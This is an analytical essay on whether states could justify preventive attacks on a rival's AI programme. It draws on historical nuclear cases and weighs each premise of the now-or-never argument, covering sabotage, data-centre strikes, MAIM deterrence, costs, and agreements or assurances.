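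Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, saying that Iran might be only months from a bomb. In March, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building one. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, bombing three nuclear sites. President Trump said the sites were "obliterated", but an early American intelligence assessment was that the strikes had set the programme back by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, so they could not check what had happened to the uranium.

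In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, in a much wider war, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They presumably did not think the first attack had settled the matter. It is too early to say whether the second will do more than delay Iran, since a state can take a decade to rebuild, as Iraq nearly did.

Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor had a more lasting result. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, though the civil war that began four years later may have been as much the reason as the bombing.

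### Errors about speed and intentions

Governments have both underestimated and overestimated how quickly rivals would build nuclear weapons. The CIA expected the first Soviet bomb later than it came. In 1960 it thought China would most probably test in 1963, which was about a year too early, and in August 1964 it expected the test too late. Israeli leaders have warned since the 1990s that Iran was a few years from a bomb.

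Such errors are especially serious when the window is short. In July 1948 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in five years, but the first Soviet test came 14 months later. An American government that had trusted this forecast and planned to act in 1950 would have been too late. If state A believes that state B's AI will be unbeatable in two years, an error as large as the CIA's would exceed the whole window. A might attack a programme that was years from success, or find that its chance had gone.

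Leaders also tended to assume that a rival would use whatever power it gained. Nitze thought that the American and Soviet systems could not coexist for long, and the French writer Raymond Aron took a similar view in 1948. Trachtenberg replies that each side would have liked to spread its system but was unwilling to risk war for it. In his view, the real danger came from a narrower dispute over how strong and independent West Germany should become, which the two sides could negotiate. Kennedy made a similar mistake about China. The worst fears about Saddam were less unreasonable, since he invaded two neighbours.

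States that attacked weapons programmes mostly delayed them, which is worth much less than stopping them permanently. Anyone who hopes to stop a rival's AI by bombing its data centres would have to explain why that would do more than delay it.

### Luck, selection and permanence

An advocate of preventive war could reply that the United States was lucky. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, coexistence could easily have ended in the catastrophe Russell feared.

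The absence of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War is only weak evidence that coexistence was a safe policy. Suppose an observer in 1950 thought it equally likely that coexistence carried a 1% or a 30% chance of nuclear war. Learning that the Cold War ended without one should lower the observer's confidence in the 30% figure only from 50% to about 41%, because a policy with a 30% chance of nuclear war still avoids it 70% of the time.

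These cases are also not a random sample. Historians study them because leaders agonised over them or because something went badly wrong, and a threat removed early and quietly may leave little to study. Even if the American, German, Chinese, Iraqi and Iranian cases were random and all five counted against striking, a strike could still have been wise in as many as 45% of all such cases, at 95% confidence.

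The best-known example in favour of acting early is Hitler's Germany, which France could probably have forced to retreat when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936. According to the Department of Defense study, Russell and Winston Churchill applied the same logic to Stalin. Kennan's judgement of Stalin distinguished the two cases, and a government could get the next such judgement wrong.

Most importantly, none of these states faced a rival whose advantage was likely to be permanent. The Soviet Union and China became able to retaliate against the United States but not to rule it, and the Americans could still respond with alliances, deterrence and arms control. If A expected B's AI to take away all such responses, the fact that things turned out well after 1949 and 1964 would not be very reassuring. A's position might be closer to that of Qin's neighbours. But A would still have to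 predict when B would become dominant and what B would do then, and it would have less evidence than the analysts who misjudged the Soviet and Chinese bombs, because they knew what a bomb could do.

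## The now-or-never argument about AI, premise by premise

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security for President Obama, wants the United States to prepare for a decision about AI much like the one Kennedy faced over the Chinese bomb. Stokes is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he considers what the United States should do if China is about to reach AGI first. The options include sabotage by infiltrators, cyberattacks and bombing Chinese data centres, as Wilkins reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). He asks the government to plan for these measures, not carry them out now. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French article on the report, Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous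 option and the most likely to lead to war.

Such plans make sense only if an attack might one day be justified. The full argument that AI could justify one has six premises:

1. B will soon become dominant.
2. B's dominance will be permanent.
3. B will use its dominance to subjugate A.
4. A can stop B by acting now, and will not be able to later.
5. A can bear the costs of acting.
6. No agreement with B, or assurance from it, would protect A.

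Stokes casts the United States as A, although American AI is currently ahead. Most other writers on the subject worry about what China would do as A.

A government that was 80% sure of each of the six premises, and treated them as independent, should be only about 26% sure of all six. But the premises are connected. For example, if B is strong enough to dominate A permanently, it is probably also strong enough to defeat a late attack. An advocate of acting early can also reply that a 26% chance of permanent subjection is enough to worry about. Still, the argument needs every premise to be at least fairly likely, and the evidence for some is much weaker than for others.

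### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash, writing for RAND, examined which beliefs would make leaders act on reasoning like this. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive measures would work, the costs of those measures, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands from a rival that has become stronger.

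They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. To attack, a state would have to believe that AGI will shift power decisively and irrevocably towards enemies committed to its destruction, and that it could prevent this by force without starting a general war that might destroy it anyway. Leaders who believed all of that "might roll the iron dice". The risk is highest if they expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if these would come quickly and the first state to develop AGI would keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

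Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive action and found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a retitled version of their paper, reports the same result.

This difference likely has several causes. Before anyone has AGI, A would have to start a war because of a forecast. Once B has AGI, it knows from experience what AGI can do and how much it would lose if A had it too. B could also use AGI to plan its attack and limit A's retaliation, making the attack more likely to succeed and less damaging to B. In Fearon's model, too, a state in such a strong position has reason to fight over a small decline in its chances. The state most tempted to start a war over AGI may therefore be the one that has just won the race and fears that its monopoly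 will not last.

Researchers disagree widely about these risks. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the high end. The latter three expect states to sabotage any bid for dominance.

### Will B soon be dominant?

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and a dominant state would have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons as well as outdo their AI. Rendall and colleagues add that superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders have no experience of it and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This skepticism makes preventive war less likely, but it doesn't show that B will fail. It could also lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

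*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost totally disempowered. That would mean either that the Communist Party lost power entirely or that China was no longer a great power. These losses would be very different. Britain lost most of its power in the twentieth century without anyone conquering it, and few people in Britain now think it should have fought the United States to prevent that. But China's leaders might regard the end of party rule as no better than defeat in war, and they would decide whether to attack.

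IAPS also points out that the race has no finish line. If the United States reached superintelligence a week before China, it would not automatically become dominant, and if Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good, China would probably not be disempowered. A therefore has to predict how large the gap will become, which is harder than predicting when B will reach a particular milestone. Governments often got even milestone predictions wrong for nuclear weapons.

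A also cannot easily observe the gap. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but not a better training method. Stokes has asked the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify drastic action.

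They would need very good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that B is within a year of dominance, and A's intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 80% of cases where the danger was real but also in 20% of cases where it was not. If they raised the alarm, the chance that B was within a year of dominance would be only about 17%. If the agencies could cut false alarms to 2% of the cases where there was no danger, that chance would rise to about 68%. A also has few past cases from which to learn how often its agencies give false alarms about AI.

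RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty about how large or near the danger is could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks. The first reaction seems more likely in a government that cares greatly about the distant future, since a small chance of the worst case can dominate its calculations.

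### Will B's dominance be permanent?

Permanent dominance is possible, but there is no good reason to think it is the most likely result of a lead in AI. A small lead could widen quickly if AI took over AI research, and AGI might protect a regime against most of the things that have brought regimes down. But followers are still copying the leaders' AI, nuclear deterrents would be very hard to neutralise, and none of the empires whose lifespans historians have compared lasted forever.

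The argument doesn't always require AI dominance to be permanent. A state that discounts the future at 3% a year would lose almost as much from a century of subjection as from endless subjection, but one that discounts it at 0.1% would lose far more if the subjection never ended.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company did. They wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave a durable first-mover advantage. That seems very hard to do, because a lead that will last forever and one that will disappear in 15 years might both start by widening rapidly. If a widening lead is equally likely in either case, seeing one should not change A's estimate of how likely the lead is to be permanent. A would learn more from whether progress levelled off, whether its own deterrent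 survived and whether B's regime held together, but by then it might be too late to act.

### Would B subjugate A?

Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a dominant state uses AI to threaten another country's survival. B might become dominant and never trample A. B might also make harsh demands about trade or territory without threatening A's survival, and A would then have much less reason to risk its survival in a war.

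A cannot be sure of B's intentions, and it may misread the evidence it has. Patell and Guest give reasons why a rival might still fear a US government plan for conquest even though private companies are building the country's most advanced AI. The government could buy the AI from the companies or become more closely involved with them, and rivals might think it already controls the companies. They cite a finding about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that surpassed human players at the board game Go: Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

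An attack could also change what B wants. Suppose a dominant B would have a 30% chance of subjugating A if A left it alone, but a 70% chance if A had attacked it first. If A's attack had a 50% chance of stopping B for good, the overall chance of subjugation would be 35%, higher than if A had not attacked. The attack would need more than a 57% chance of success to reduce the risk, even ignoring the harm from the war itself. Advocates of acting early tend to treat B's hostility as fixed. That may be reasonable if B is already committed to destroying A, but otherwise a failed attack might make B an enemy.

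### Would acting now stop B?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring bids for AI dominance with the threat of sabotage, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), describe it as a counterpart to nuclear mutually assured destruction. Under MAIM, they explain, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance can expect preventive sabotage by its rivals. This could range from secretly spoiling a model's training to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading states already deter one another in this way.

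If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, because B expects sabotage and never makes the attempt. But the threat is less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a bid for dominance may look like ordinary research. B could believe it was only training a slightly better model when A believed its own independence was at risk. A state with secure nuclear weapons can also wait until after an attack to respond, but A would have to sabotage B's AI before it became too powerful. MAIM therefore makes now-or-never reasoning a standing policy, and A would have to decide in advance how much evidence would justify sabotage.

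Recent attacks show that data centres are easy to damage. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in response to the American and Israeli attack on Iran. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* says the strikes damaged buildings, cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Iranian state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. According to Georgia Tech, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data centre run by the state-owned Bank Sepah on 11 March. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also reportedly threatened the Stargate AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates if the United States bombed Iran's electricity grid (Washington Times, 2026).

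None of these attacks was meant to stop a rival from developing advanced AI. The countries involved were already at war, and Iran hit sites in neighbouring states rather than in the United States. Most American and Chinese data centres are inside their own countries, and Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that this protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. It also warns that a country could come to depend on a few dozen very large sites. Brookings notes that data centres are expensive to hide, so an enemy would know where to aim.

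Destroying a country's computers can delay its AI programme without stopping it. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models this delay by comparing a country's progress after an attack with its progress without one. It varies how much computing power the attack destroys, whether it also hits the supply chain and whether the attacks continue. To see why these details matter, suppose that B's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and that A destroys 90% of the stock in one attack but leaves B's suppliers able to deliver as many new chips as before. The last column shows how much earlier B would have had the same number of chips without the attack.

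| Time after the attack | Chips without the attack | Chips after the attack | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 | 0.1 | 40 months |
| 1 year | 2 | 1.1 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 4 | 3.1 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 8 | 7.1 | 2 months |

The setback shrinks because, in a fast-growing industry, most of the chips B will have in three years do not exist yet. B might lose more ground in AI than in chips, since its researchers would have fewer computers for experiments in the meantime. But A could prevent the recovery only by destroying the factories too or by bombing B repeatedly, which would be a war against a major power.

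B's government could also give all its remaining chips to its leading AI project. If that project normally used a quarter of the country's chips, it could have as many as before even after an attack destroyed three quarters of them. The attack would then do more harm to banks, hospitals and ordinary businesses than to the programme A wanted to stop.

Cyberattacks might be harder to trace than bombs and could do damage that bombs would not, such as corrupting a model without its developers noticing. According to Georgia Tech, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a data centre linked to the Russian military in 2024. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Once B discovered the attack, it could restore a clean copy and improve its security, so A might not be able to use the same method again.

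B can make all of this harder by spreading its computing power over many protected sites. Burdette and Demelash recommend such measures because an attack that cannot succeed is less tempting. This advice conflicts with MAIM, which deters bids for dominance only if AI programmes remain vulnerable. A may attack in a panic if B's data centres are easy to destroy, but it can no longer deter B by threatening them if they are nearly impossible to destroy. Which is more dangerous depends on whether B could really become dominant. A state that doubts this should prefer well-protected data centres on both sides.

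The premise also requires that later action would fail. Later action is more likely to fail if B has time to disperse its computers and use better AI to defend them. But A may be able to preserve some of its options while it waits and learns more. And if an attack now would gain only a few months, A may be choosing between two attacks that would both fail.

### Could A bear the costs?

The main danger of striking early is nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop activity that looks harmless. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike Chinese data centres because of how China might use them in future. But Rendall and colleagues think either country might risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage,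 as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

Even a small risk of nuclear war can outweigh the benefit of attacking. At a discount rate of 3%, a permanent loss of 10 a year from subjection adds up to 333 for A. If A has an even chance of being permanently subjugated without an attack, and an attack would halve that chance, attacking would reduce A's expected loss by 83. If nuclear war would be ten times as bad as permanent subjection, a 2.5% risk of it would cancel that whole gain. A more patient state would reach the same 2.5% figure if it thought nuclear war would still be ten times as bad as permanent subjection over the longer period it cares about.

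A might choose a less dangerous method. Wilkins reports Stokes's suggestion that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". This is plausible for an attack that B never notices or that delays its work by a few weeks. But an attack that took away B's only chance of becoming dominant would give B far more reason to retaliate. A should therefore not assume that it could end B's programme with as little risk of retaliation as minor sabotage carries.

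Secret attacks can also cause wars by accident. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems. Both states expect to win, but the first might have compromised if it had known about the intrusion. They also warn that an AI race would increase the chance of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A state that wanted to cut off its rival's chip supply would have an extra reason to act there.

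Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* uses the same harms to argue against racing for superintelligence. If superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, the United States has a reason to race, but China then has a reason to attack before the United States wins. Anyone who thinks the race is worth winning for that advantage should therefore also expect racing to be extremely dangerous.

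This argument works best if both governments hold that belief, and Rendall and colleagues' doubts suggest that they may not. Washington could race because it believed in superintelligence, while Beijing, unconvinced, stayed calm at least until there was clear evidence of an intelligence explosion. Beijing might then change its mind within a few weeks, and a race that had looked safe for years could suddenly become dangerous, with little time left to negotiate.

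### Could an agreement or assurance protect A?

A dominant B could break almost any promise, so advocates of acting early argue that A should not rely on one. Patell and Guest quote Hendrycks and Khoja, who claim that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest reply that the United States could try to earn at least some of that trust by demonstrating restraint, which they present as a way to protect the country from attack, not as a favour to its rivals.

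One way is to set up penalties for aggression in advance, which specialists call tying hands. The president might promise publicly never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. But a future aggressor would make the same promise. If B could gain 1,000 by subjugating A and would lose only 50 by breaking its word, A learns almost nothing from the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

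B could also take an action that would make it very difficult or impossible to trample rivals, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". They also discuss writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to avoid building AI with certain capabilities. Such measures don't depend on B's leaders staying friendly, but A would need to verify them. A published rule in one model would not reassure A much if B could secretly train another model without it.

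These measures may be more useful than they seem, because they don't have to remove China's fear on their own. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use one to destroy China. If China puts the chances of these three things at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones come true, it would estimate its overall chance of being destroyed this way at 10%. If American restraint reduces the last figure to 10%, the overall chance falls to 2.5%.

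At a discount rate of 3%, a 10% chance of permanent subjection would not justify China fighting a war that did it 100 units of harm, even if the war was certain to prevent subjection. At a rate of 0.1%, even a 2.5% chance would justify the war. Restraint is therefore most likely to work on governments that are moderately worried and care mainly about the next few decades.

B could also share what it gains from AI. If sharing reduced A's yearly loss from 10 to 4, then at a discount rate of 3% A's total loss from permanent subjection would fall from 333 to 133. A war that cost 100 would then need a 75% chance of success to be worthwhile, instead of 30%. But B could stop yearly payments once A was helpless. A would be safer with something it could keep, such as advanced chips or better defensive technology, although B would narrow its own lead by handing these over.

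*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an approach that depends less on B's promises. It draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, when a state that could survive a first strike had less need to launch its own missiles in a hurry. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

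A state in A's position could do the same. If it believed it could survive B's lead, it could wait to see whether B became dangerous. This strategy would fail if B could overcome every defence, so A would be betting that B's dominance would be incomplete or slow to arrive. That looks like a better bet than attacking, because a nuclear power is hard to disarm and an attack would probably only delay B. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, mutual restraint and assurance over threats of preventive war.

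The remaining possibility is an agreement that limits both sides. Root's game-theoretic study of the race, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that adding risks such as misuse and misaligned AI to the model could create conditions for cooperation. In Tan's model, such dangers fail to slow the race only because a player who waits alone gains no protection from them. An agreement could make both sides wait, and the shared danger gives each a reason to want one.

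Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre on international security, likewise argues that no country can manage some of the most serious AI risks alone, and wants AI safety on the agenda of high-level talks with the United States. Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Before the leaders' talks that month, Stokes had said he hoped at most that both sides would find them constructive.

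A channel for incidents could still prevent some wars. If a software error caused a large training run to fail while both countries were planning sabotage, B might suspect an attack, and A could use the channel to deny responsibility and offer evidence. But better communication would not solve the commitment problem. To solve that, the two countries would have to agree on limits that each could verify, while A could still insist on them. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might help to monitor arms control agreements and make commitments binding.

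### How belief in permanence can cause a war

The belief that B's dominance would be permanent can cause a war even if it is false, because A decides whether to attack based on what it believes. Suppose A is certain that B will become dominant, but does not know whether this will last ten years or forever. A would lose 100 by attacking and would have an even chance of preventing B's dominance. At a discount rate of 3%, A's loss from B's dominance would be 86 if it lasted ten years and 333 if it were permanent. A should then attack if it thinks the chance of permanence is above about 46%. If a persuasive report raised A's estimate from 40% to 50%, A would go to war although nothing about B had changed. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the threshold would be just over 1%.

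B may respond to A's fears in ways that appear to confirm them. If B learns that A is considering an attack, it has reason to hide its most advanced work, disperse its data centres and hurry to finish before A is ready. A would expect the same behaviour from a rival seeking dominance. B might then conclude that an attack was imminent and start a pre-emptive war, even if it had never intended to subjugate anyone. Published plans for bombing data centres could start this sequence, even if the bombing is meant as a last resort.

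The belief that AI dominance would be permanent also speeds up the race. Frelinger and Mueller trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and enduring advantage. A government that expects this has less reason to stop for safety tests or share information. It also has less reason to trust a treaty, because the other side could gain that advantage by cheating successfully once.

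Clark describes the resulting dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Leaders need to understand how powerful AI may become in order to prepare for it, but that understanding may make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would be a poor solution, since they might suddenly learn the truth during a crisis. It would be better to explain to leaders that how powerful AI might become and how long one country's advantage might last are separate questions. The evidence that AI could become very powerful is much stronger than the evidence that such an advantage would be permanent.

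Governments also influence what their rivals believe. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan may help build support for American AI companies, but it also gives Chinese leaders a reason to fear the consequences of losing.
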